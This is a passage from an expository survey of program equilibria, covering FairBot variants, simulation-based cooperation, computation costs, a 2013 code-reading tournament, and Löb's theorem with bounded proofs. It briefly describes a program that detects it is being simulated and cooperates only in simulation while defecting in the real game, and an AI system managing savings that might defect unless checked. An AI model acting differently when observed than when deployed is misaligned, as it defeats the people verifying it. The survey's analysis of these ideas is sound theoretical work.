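Bill and Rose must therefore choose among the equilibria. Rose would like both of them to submit the program that lets her defect half the time, and Bill would like both to submit the one that lets him do so. If each submits their own favourite, the texts don't match, both programs carry out the punishment, and both players get 0. The theorem shows which agreements would be stable once the players reach them, but it doesn't show how to reach one. If Bill and Rose can talk beforehand and settle on a text, the programs enforce the agreement. Two strangers who submit programs without talking have little reason to expect a match.

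### Simulation that stops at random

A program could avoid depending on the exact wording of its opponent's code by responding to what the code does. One such program runs its opponent, with itself as the opponent's input, and copies the result. If both players submit it, each copy starts another and none ever chooses a move, as with the two programs that tried to predict each other. More time alone would not solve the problem. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, notes that for two players who each share only if the other would, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent, and working through the regress doesn't settle which one happens.

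Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple fix, the $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot:

1. With probability $\epsilon$, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its input, and do what it does.

Suppose Bill and Rose both submit this program with $\epsilon = 0.05$. Bill's program will probably simulate Rose's, which will probably simulate his, and so on. But each run has a 5% chance of cooperating outright, so the chain eventually ends. The last program cooperates, and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so Bill's program cooperates too. The chain averages $1/0.05 = 20$ runs, counting the first, and only about 0.6% of chains are longer than 100.

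To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose Rose submits some other program, which cooperates with Bill's with probability $p$. His program then cooperates with probability $\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p$. Each time it does so she gains 3, and each time she cooperates she pays 1, so her expected payoff is

$$3\big[\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p\big] - p = 3\epsilon + p\,(2 - 3\epsilon)$$

If $\epsilon$ is below 2/3, her expected payoff increases with $p$, so full cooperation is her best reply. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, she gets 2 if she always cooperates and an average of 0.15 if she always defects. Oesterheld gives the same limit of 2/3 for a version of the game with every payoff 1 higher, and adds that the two players can use different values of $\epsilon$ as long as at least one is above zero.

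An added comment no longer matters, because the grounded FairBot gives the same treatment to programs that behave the same way. It can also cooperate with quite different designs. Oesterheld proves that it cooperates with several programs that look for a proof about their opponent before they cooperate, because playing against it is much like playing against a copy of oneself. CliqueBot, however, defects because the grounded FairBot's text differs from its own. CliqueBot's owner then gets 0.15 on average, and the grounded FairBot's owner gets $-0.05$.

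The calculation assumes that Rose's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. This holds in the mathematical model because the program receives the same input both times and has no other information. On a real computer, a program might be able to check a clock or find out which process started it. If that let Rose's program cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, Rose would get 3 and Bill would get $-1$.

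Oesterheld likens the program to tit-for-tat, except that the earlier rounds take place only in simulation. He generalises the method to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs that play a single round. These programs can use only the most recent simulated round, which limits the equilibria they can sustain.

### More than two players

If programs in a three-player game simulate both opponents, each run that doesn't stop at once starts two more. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the average number of simulations nearly doubles at each level. The probability $h$ that the process finishes satisfies $h = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)h^2$, because a run finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, when $\epsilon$ is below one half, $h$ is at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, which is about 5% here.

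Simulating one opponent at random and copying the result always finishes, and in some games it is enough to sustain cooperation. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, anyone who defects will cause the others to defect fairly often, regardless of who started it. But in another of the paper's games, it matters who defected first. Bill and Rose each choose between giving 3 to every player, including themselves, and taking 8. A third player, Carol, can do nothing, or fine one of them 3 and give the money to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. Bill gains 5 by defecting, but loses 3 if Rose defects in response and another 3 if Carol fines him, so it takes both responses to deter him. If Carol simulates Rose and sees her defect, Carol can't tell whether Rose defected first or is punishing Bill.

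In the paper's solution, each program first draws a random number that sets how many imaginary earlier rounds it will simulate. It then controls the random numbers the simulated programs receive, so that each is in an earlier round than its simulator. The process therefore has to end, and Carol's program receives a complete imaginary history, including who defected first. The simulated programs have no information about how many rounds come after theirs, so they can't wait until the last one to defect. The programs also need to store their results. Otherwise they repeat the same simulations so often that the expected running time is infinite, even though they finish with probability 1.

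If all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, this method sustains every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. Without shared randomness, it can fail, as in an example where three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead try to steal a larger share or hire a lawyer. The first two thieves in a fixed order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing. One lawyer can't stop a thief, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

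With shared randomness, the two honest pirates see the same imaginary history, so they can both hire lawyers when the first pirate steals, and he gets 9 instead of 10. Now suppose that each program has its own random numbers, and the first pirate submits a program that steals with probability 3/4. Each of the others simulates it separately, and each sees a theft with probability 3/4. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The rest of the time, he gets 14 if he really steals and 10 if he doesn't, or 13 on average. His expected payoff is

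$$\tfrac{9}{16} \times 9 + \tfrac{7}{16} \times 13 = 10.75,$$

which is more than he gets by cooperating. If the others respond by stealing instead, he still gets about 10.66. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that, without shared randomness, no programs that rely only on simulation can sustain full cooperation here, provided they don't deliberately run forever as a punishment. Text matching does sustain it, since both honest pirates read the same altered text. Simulation is more robust to differences in wording, but in games like this one it can enforce fewer agreements.

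### When computation costs something

The approaches above don't penalize computing time. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies a player's payoff by $\delta^t$ if their program takes $t$ steps, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1. He suggests about $1 - 10^{-12}$ for the computers of the time. A program that takes a billion steps then loses about 0.1% of its payoff, and one that takes a trillion steps loses about 63%. A program that never finishes gets nothing, so the rules don't need to ban infinite loops.

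Fortnow's programs are deterministic, although players may choose among them at random. Each program checks whether the other is the expected partner. If it isn't, the program simulates it to find its exact move, then plays whatever most hurts the other program's owner. This punishment is harsher than the one in Tennenholtz's proof, so it sustains more agreements. In matching pennies, for example, a player who tosses a coin can win half the time against any fixed strategy, but a deterministic program always loses to an opponent that simulates it.

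The programs can also create their own shared randomness. Each player writes a random string of zeros and ones into their program, and each program combines the two strings, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The result is random as long as either player chose at random, so neither can bias it. Bill and Rose could use it to decide which of them gets a prize they can't divide. Each program must still recognise the rest of the other's text, so the method has the same weakness as CliqueBot.

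Even a tiny penalty for computation time can undo an agreement. Fortnow gives a game in which one player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1, the most it can ever get. Reading the other program would take a few steps and bring no benefit, so that player prefers a program that answers immediately. In other games, the penalty makes an equilibrium possible. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins $100, with a tie splitting the prize. No ordinary equilibrium exists, because there is always a higher number. But both players can submit a program that outputs 1 when it faces its expected partner, and otherwise simulates the other program and outputs a number one higher. A player who deviates then gets nothing, because their program either loses or runs forever.

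### Paying to simulate someone

Often only one side can simulate the other, and doing so takes effort. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study this case with an example about Alice, who is deciding whether to let a company's AI system manage her $100,000 in savings. If it cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and the company split. If it defects, the company takes everything. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer run the AI system in isolation and find out which it will do. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

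| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, the company would defect, so Alice walks away. Even with simulation, full cooperation isn't stable. If the AI always cooperated, Alice would stop paying to simulate it, and the company would then have a reason to cheat. In the cooperative equilibrium, the company defects 7% of the time, which makes simulating worth exactly what it costs. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts without simulating with probability 1/6, which leaves the company indifferent between cooperating for a certain $25,000 and defecting for a one-in-six chance of $150,000. Her expected gain is $16,250 and the company's is $25,000, so both do better than if she walked away.

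If the price of simulating falls to $1,000, the company defects only 1% of the time, but Alice still simulates five times in six. How often she simulates depends on how much the company stands to gain by defecting, which the price doesn't affect.

Being able to simulate someone isn't always an advantage. Suppose Bill can simulate Rose at a small cost in this game:

| | Rose goes left | Rose goes right |
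|---|---|---|
| Bill goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Bill goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Rose does better by going left whatever Bill does, so without simulation Bill goes down and gets 2. If she expects him to simulate her, she has a reason to go right, because he will then go up and she will get 2 instead of 1. The old equilibrium still exists, but simulation adds another in which Bill gets less than 1. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which simulation harms both players, because they can cooperate only if the simulated player can keep something private.

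Alice's check also assumed that she could predict exactly what Bob's robot would do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens if she can learn only the probabilities. Here, the robot offers to invest her $100,000. If it cooperates, she and Bob each earn $20,000, and if it defects, Bob gets the whole $100,000. If the robot cooperates with probability $k$, trusting it is worth $20k - 100(1-k)$ thousand dollars to her on average, which is positive when $k$ is above 5/6. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more than slightly over 5/6 of the time, so Alice gains almost nothing by trusting it, too little to pay for the simulation. If she stops simulating, Bob has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates at all, so she walks away as before.

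Giving Alice the option of trusting the robot with less money can restore cooperation. Suppose that partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it defects, and that the robot can't tell which option she chose. She now prefers full trust only if $k$ is at least 75/85, or about 88%. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason to keep $k$ that high. At that level Alice expects to make nearly $6,000, which is enough to cover a simulation cost of $2,000. This works for a particular class of games, but in general it is NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players.

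Randomising doesn't help an opponent of the grounded FairBot in the same way, since that program simply copies what it sees. Alice's difficulty is that after simulating she does whatever is best for her at that point, so she can't credibly threaten to walk away over a small chance of theft. A program submitted in advance can carry out such a threat. In a trust game from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, the first player can keep $3 or send it, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player either returns $4 or keeps it all. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return it. If the second player is greedy with probability $q$, that player's expected payoff is

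$$(1-q)^2(2 + 4q) = 2 - 6q^2 + 4q^3,$$

which is highest at $q = 0$. With only one simulation it would be $(1-q)(2+4q)$, and being greedy a quarter of the time would raise it from 2 to 2.25.

### A tournament of programs that read each other

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong entered 21 programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Each program played every other program once, received its opponent's source code as input, and had ten seconds to answer. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and moved at random, and the winner was biased towards defection. Glass takes this as a sign that attempts to analyse the opponent's code failed.

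Some of the ranking was luck, though. Three entries that cooperated with everyone scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner ranked third by average score. The new leader cooperated with a program that always cooperates, but against almost everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected. The delay targeted opponents that used simulation, since one that ran this program twice would run out of time and lose a point. The runner-up contained a check on whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly, but in practice it defected against everybody.

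So the reruns don't support ignoring the code as the best strategy, but they don't support cooperation either. Programs that nearly always defected did well because many opponents would cooperate with a plain DefectBot. Some participants blamed the unfamiliar language, which made it hard to write programs that use an opponent's code. Others thought that the more ambitious entrants had prepared for sophisticated opponents but met mostly simple ones. An equilibrium guarantees only that a program is a good reply to one specific partner, and in an open tournament entrants don't know which programs they will face. In a follow-up tournament in 2014, the organisers made simulation a built-in function.

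### Acting on moves instead of goals

None of the programs that cooperated in these games had to work out what its opponent wanted. CliqueBot checks only the opponent's source code, and the grounded FairBot checks only the opponent's simulated move. Both therefore treat a greedy player and a generous one the same way if the two submit the same program.

The people who write the programs may still need to know something about goals. The punishments in the folk theorems work only if their author knows what the other player would dislike. The grounded FairBot gives Rose a reason to cooperate only if its author has judged her payoffs roughly correctly. If she values Bill's cooperation at $g$ and loses $k$ by cooperating, she gains by cooperating only if $\epsilon$ is below $1 - k/g$. With $g = 3$ and $k = 1$, this gives the limit of 2/3. If she valued his cap at only 1.04 and her own at 1, the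 limit would be below 0.04, and she would defect against a program with $\epsilon = 0.05$.

Bill is well protected even if he has misjudged her. When her program cooperates with probability $p$, his expected payoff is

$$3p - \big[\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p\big] = p\,(2 + \epsilon) - \epsilon$$

This is never less than $-\epsilon$. Whatever she wants, he can expect to lose at most 0.05, as long as he simulates the program she really runs and it behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real run.

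## Cooperation by proof, and the cost of long proofs

The ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates without looking at its opponent. This ends the chain of simulations, but it also gives a defector a small gain. The original FairBot avoids this risk by reading the opponent's code and cooperating only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), FairBot searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A simple code turns any text into a number, so PA can express facts about programs and even its own proofs.

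FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, whose only instruction is to cooperate, because there is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove false statements about what programs do, so there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so we might expect both to find no proof and defect. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate in an unpublished draft, and his argument relies on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

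### Löb's theorem

Write $\vdash P$ if PA proves the statement $P$, and $\Box P$ for the sentence "PA has a proof of $P$". The first is a claim that we make about PA from outside, while the second is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear inside a PA proof. Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{If } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

In words, if PA can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$ itself. PA can't prove that implication for every statement, though it sounds like it should be able to. Critch shows why with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If PA could prove "if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem PA could prove the hypothesis, even though it is false.

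If $P$ is a contradiction such as $0 = 1$, then $\Box P \to P$ states that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves $0 = 1$. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it is a problem for PrudentBot, discussed below, and for any agent that wants to trust its own proofs.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, built with much the same trick that lets a program contain its own text. Assume that PA proves $\Box P \to P$.

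1. Construct a sentence $\Psi$ that PA can prove equivalent to "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$", or $\Box\Psi \to P$.
2. Suppose $\Psi$ is provable. Then $\Box\Psi \to P$ is provable too. PA can also check the proof of $\Psi$, so $\Box\Psi$ is provable. Together these give a proof of $P$. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box\Psi \to \Box P$.
3. By assumption, PA proves $\Box P \to P$. It therefore proves $\Box\Psi \to P$.
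4. But $\Box\Psi \to P$ is equivalent to $\Psi$, so PA has now proved $\Psi$.
5. PA can check that proof, so it proves $\Box\Psi$. With step 3, this gives $P$.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a FairBot, perhaps in different programming languages. Let $A$ be "Bill's program cooperates" and $B$ be "Rose's program cooperates". Anyone who reads the code can see that if a proof of $A$ exists, Rose's program will find it and cooperate, and that the same holds with the roles reversed. PA can prove both facts:

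$$\Box A \to B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box B \to A.$$

A proof that both programs cooperate would contain a proof that each does. So PA can also prove

$$\Box(A \land B) \;\to\; (\Box A \land \Box B) \;\to\; (A \land B).$$

This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with $A \land B$ as $P$. PA therefore proves $A \land B$. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Contrary to the first impression, neither program has to wait for the other to finish. A proof that both will cooperate exists whether or not either program has found it yet, and it doesn't have to follow the other program's search step by step. Löb's theorem supplies this proof, which rules out mutual defection. That outcome looks self-consistent because two programs that found no proof would both defect, but it would require that no proof exist.

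FairBot is also safe from exploitation. If it cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the opponent does cooperate. This argument holds however clever the opponent is and whatever it wants, provided that the code FairBot examines is the code the opponent runs. Bill can then never get the payoff of −1, whereas the grounded FairBot's owner loses a little on average to a defector.

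For a pair of FairBots to be a program equilibrium, they must cooperate with each other, and neither player must be able to gain by switching programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) checks these conditions separately. Löb's theorem establishes that the FairBots cooperate. Rose can't gain by switching because she would get more than 2 only if her new program defected while Bill's FairBot cooperated, which soundness rules out.

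Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with programs written differently from itself. Barasz and colleagues show that the two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different axioms, as long as both systems can prove everything that some common system proves, and the common system can carry out the argument above.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

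1. The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. The opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with everyone. The payoffs to each program's owner are as follows:

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The second test needs a stronger proof system than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, so to show that FairBot passes, PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists therefore means proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. PrudentBot instead uses PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

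The first test stays in PA because, if both tests used PA+1, PrudentBot could not cooperate with a copy of itself. It would have to prove in PA+1 that PA+1 is consistent. With the tests in different systems, PA can prove that the second test succeeds against FairBot and PrudentBot. The circular argument that worked for two FairBots then works for the remaining test.

Critch and colleagues point out an advantage of defecting against CooperateBot, though doing so may seem harsh. In a population of programs, PrudentBots could drive out CooperateBots, which would leave DefectBots with fewer programs to exploit.

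PrudentBot's test against a third program is also hard to avoid. Barasz and colleagues consider programs that act only on what they can prove about their opponents' moves. They show that if such a program never checks how its opponent plays against third parties, it can cooperate with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot. The forum post *yet more modal combat* describes a program that avoids this check by using a weak and a strong proof system. It cooperates if the strong system proves that the opponent cooperates and the weak system does not, and otherwise defects. With PA as the weak system and PA+1 as the strong one, this program cooperates with itself and defects against CooperateBot. But it and FairBot defect against each other, because FairBot would need a PA proof that a search in PA had failed in order to cooperate.

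### Proofs of limited length

FairBot would search forever if no proof existed, so a real program needs a limit. The bounded version is now usually called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and its proof budget $k$ is the greatest length of proof it can search for:

```
DupocBot(k), given the opponent's program:
    search all texts of up to k symbols for a proof that
        the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)
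    if the search finds one, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

With a tiny budget, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because the shortest proof that CooperateBot cooperates exceeds the budget. Two DupocBots with a large budget cooperate with each other, but this is less obvious. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got it wrong at first. In later talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% still expected defection after five minutes of discussion.

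Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let $p[k]$ be a statement about a number $k$, and let $\Box_n$ mean "has a proof of at most $n$ symbols". Suppose that $f(k)$ is an increasing, computable function that grows faster than the logarithm of $k$. In the form that Critch and colleagues use, the theorem is:

$$\text{If } \vdash \forall k > k_1 \big(\Box_{f(k)}\, p[k] \to p[k]\big), \text{ then for some } k_2,\;\; \vdash \forall k > k_2\;\, p[k].$$

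It assumes four things about the proof system:

- The system can express every computable function.
- It can write the number $k$ in about $\log k$ symbols, as ordinary decimal or binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- If a proof has $n$ symbols, the system can verify it with a second proof whose length is at most some fixed multiple of $n$.

To apply the theorem, let $p[k]$ be "DupocBot($k$) cooperates with a copy of itself" and let $f(k) = k$. If $p[k]$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes $p[k]$ true. The theorem requires the system to prove this implication, which it can do from DupocBot's code. So the two programs cooperate for every sufficiently large $k$.

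The proof fits within the budget because a single proof of fixed length covers all large values of $k$. Applying it to a particular $k$ adds only a few lines containing that number. A budget of a trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write, so as the budget grows, it soon exceeds the proof's length.

Critch's result also covers programs that differ from DupocBot. Suppose two programs have different code and different budgets, and each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. They will both cooperate if their budgets are large enough and increase sufficiently with the length of the opponent's code.

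Nobody seems to know how large the budget must be. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem and asks how much longer the proof of the conclusion in Löb's theorem must be than the proof of its premise. Until someone finds a bound with explicit numbers, a programmer can know from the theorem that a suitable budget exists, but not which one to choose.

Searching is also slow. With 100 possible characters, there are $10^{2000}$ texts of 1,000 characters, so DupocBot can't check them all. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds in whatever order the programs search. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they will finish in a fraction of a second. This answer works well for opponents like the ones the programmers expected. A program that meets unfamiliar opponents would need a more general way to find proofs, and finding them gets harder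 the more the two designs differ.

### A trusting program that defects

CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt:

```
CupodBot(k), given the opponent's program:
    search all texts of up to k symbols for a proof that
        the opponent defects against CupodBot(k)
    if the search finds one, defect
    otherwise, cooperate
```

Critch and colleagues prove that, for large budgets, two DupocBots cooperate and get 2 each, while two CupodBots defect and get 0. Most people would expect the CupodBots to get along better, because a CupodBot defects only when it has a proof that the opponent is defecting too, so it never exploits anyone. DupocBot can exploit others but can't be exploited.

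The reasoning is the same in both cases. A proof that two CupodBots will defect would make them defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. In each case the programs bring about the outcome they are trying to prove. Critch and colleagues compare this to a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Löb's theorem implies that a patient who reasons in the right way will come to believe in the cure, and it will then work.

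They draw a practical lesson for organisations about to reveal how they make decisions. Two organisations that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal may stop cooperating once they do. Both would be safer adopting a rule like DupocBot's before the disclosure. This is only an analogy, since organisations don't search for formal proofs, but it is plausible that more openness can make cooperation worse under the wrong rules.

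Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though it seems that each will do so only if the other does. As with two DupocBots, this is because a proof that both cooperate would also prove each program's condition. CIMCIC and DupocBot also cooperate with each other.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

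Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped, but the proof was difficult because the proof system might not treat the two actions alike. For example, if it represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a short proof about one action may have no equally short counterpart about the other.

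Duclaux and colleagues solve this by choosing a suitable proof system. They add two symbols to PA, $c_C$ for cooperation and $c_D$ for defection, along with an axiom that makes one equal to 0 and the other equal to 1 but leaves open which is which. They also include the same axiom with the two symbols exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Swapping $c_C$ and $c_D$ throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. They call this operation transposition.

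When DupocBot and CupodBot play each other with the same budget, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Transposition swaps both the programs and the actions, which turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But then DupocBot would have falsely proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. So both searches fail, DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot's owner gets 3 and CupodBot's gets −1. Unlike the result for two DupocBots, this holds for every budget, however small.

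For large budgets, the payoffs to each program's owner are now:

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against DupocBot | against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

DupocBot does at least as well as CupodBot against all four opponents. The result against CupodBot is less general than the others because it assumes that both programs have the same budget and depends on a proof system that Duclaux and colleagues designed to be symmetrical.

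### An error and a machine-checked library

Duclaux and colleagues also correct a mistake in the 2022 paper about DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". DIMCID defects against CooperateBot, but Critch and colleagues set this match as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Their answer seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

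But in formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. It shows that "DIMCID cooperates" is false, so a few more lines turn it into a proof of the conditional. DIMCID finds this second proof and defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, so by Löb's theorem DIMCID does defect for large budgets, whatever its opponent is. It follows that DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other, which settles another open problem from 2022.

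Critch and colleagues understand these programs as well as anyone, so the error suggests that informal reasoning about such programs isn't reliable. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The library has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents over about two months. A reader doesn't have to trust those agents, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof. But a reader must still check that the ten basic definitions describe the intended game, because the kernel doesn't check that.

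More than half of the library deals with one assumption made by Critch and colleagues, that the system can verify a proof of $n$ symbols with another proof whose length is proportional to $n$. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker version for their system, in which the length of the second proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in $n$. This weaker bound is enough because the argument only involves verifying proofs that are very short compared with the budget.

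The library covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs if we include each program paired with a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69 pairs for large budgets. The outcomes of the other nine all depend on the same kind of open question.

### Proving that a search found nothing

A program that searches for a proof of up to $k$ symbols can display the proof if it finds one, but it has no similar evidence to show if the search fails, and its opponent may need to know that it failed. One can always prove the failure by listing every text of up to $k$ symbols and showing that none of them proves the statement, but that list is vastly longer than $k$ symbols. The question is whether the failure also has a proof that fits within $k$ symbols.

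Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that this isn't always possible:

```
AntiBot(k), playing a copy of itself:
    search all texts of up to k symbols for a proof that
        AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)
    if the search finds one, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

If AntiBot found a proof of at most $k$ symbols that it defects, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. A sound system has no wrong proofs, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects" is therefore true, but has no proof of at most $k$ symbols. This means that some failed searches have no certificate within the budget, where a certificate is a proof of at most $k$ symbols that shows what the program does after the search fails. AntiBot's certificate would have to prove that it defects, and the search has already failed to find such a proof.

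The match between DupocBot and CupodBot is another example. CupodBot cooperates because its search fails. If a proof that CupodBot cooperates fit within the budget, DupocBot would find it and cooperate too.

These examples show that some failed searches have no short certificate, but in other matches nobody knows whether one exists. One such match is CupodTrollBot against DupocBot. CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent's text is CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. A person can see this at once, but DupocBot needs a proof of at most $k$ symbols that a search of budget $k$ failed. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot cooperates.

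A person finds this easy because we take the proof system's consistency for granted. DupocBot can easily prove that its own text differs from CupodBot's, but it must also prove that the system has no proof of the opposite in at most $k$ symbols. If the system had a short proof of a contradiction, it could prove anything in a few more lines, including that DupocBot is CupodBot. So DupocBot must prove, in effect, that the system has no proof of a contradiction in about $k$ symbols.

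Write $\mathrm{Con}(n)$ for the statement that no proof of at most $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction. This is weaker than full consistency, and the system can prove it for each particular $n$, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. According to Duclaux and colleagues, results by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák show that the proof needs at least $n^\varepsilon$ symbols for some $\varepsilon$ above zero. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and $n$ were a trillion, this lower bound would be a million symbols, far below a limit of a trillion. But a lower bound doesn't show that a proof of that length exists. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about $n$ symbols are enough.

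Any proof that let DupocBot cooperate with CupodTrollBot could be extended by a few lines into a proof of roughly $\mathrm{Con}(k)$ in roughly $k$ symbols. Showing that they cooperate is therefore at least as hard as showing that the answer to the open question is yes.

DupocBot has four undecided matches:

| Opponent | What the opponent does | Which failed search matters |
|---|---|---|
| CupodTrollBot | Defects if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot | CupodTrollBot's own |
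| DBot | Runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite | DupocBot's, against DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise tests it against more programs | DupocBot's, against DefectBot |
| DIMDID | Defects if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent will defect" | DIMDID's own |

The other five are CIMCIC's matches with CupodBot, CupodTrollBot, DBot, EBot and DupocTrollBot, a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is DupocBot. The match with CupodBot depends on two unknown facts and could end in mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or CupodBot cooperating while CIMCIC defects. For their experiments on partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues first assume that the short proofs don't exist, then repeat the analysis assuming that they do.

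The same difficulty affects PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a limited budget exists, and Duclaux and colleagues provide one. But its second test requires a proof that its opponent's search against DefectBot fails. The unbounded version can find that proof because it runs the second test in PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent. The bounded version runs both tests in the same system with the same budget, so it isn't known whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with itself. A much larger budget for the second test might help, since a proof of the failure always exists at some length. But the designer would have to know how long the opponent's search can be and allow a much longer one.

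### What this means for neural networks

All the programs above are only a few lines long. A language model may have billions of weights, and nobody can write a short proof of what it will do in general. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their programs and such models. They don't run the proof searches even for their own programs, because the searches would take far too long. Instead, they prove what the outcomes would be.

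Proof length alone is a serious problem. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and a statement about a program has to identify that program. Ten billion 16-bit weights take up 160 billion bits, and a trained network probably doesn't have a much shorter exact description. DupocBot would need a limit on proof length of that order just to fit the statement to be proved.

DupocBot has an easier task than someone trying to verify a network in general, because it only has to know what the network does on one input, DupocBot's own code. If the network just reads the code and answers, a complete record of that calculation amounts to a proof of its answer, though an enormous one. This is effectively simulation, and it doesn't reproduce what happens between two FairBots. For that, the network would also have to cooperate because it had found a proof about DupocBot, which is not how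 current language models decide.

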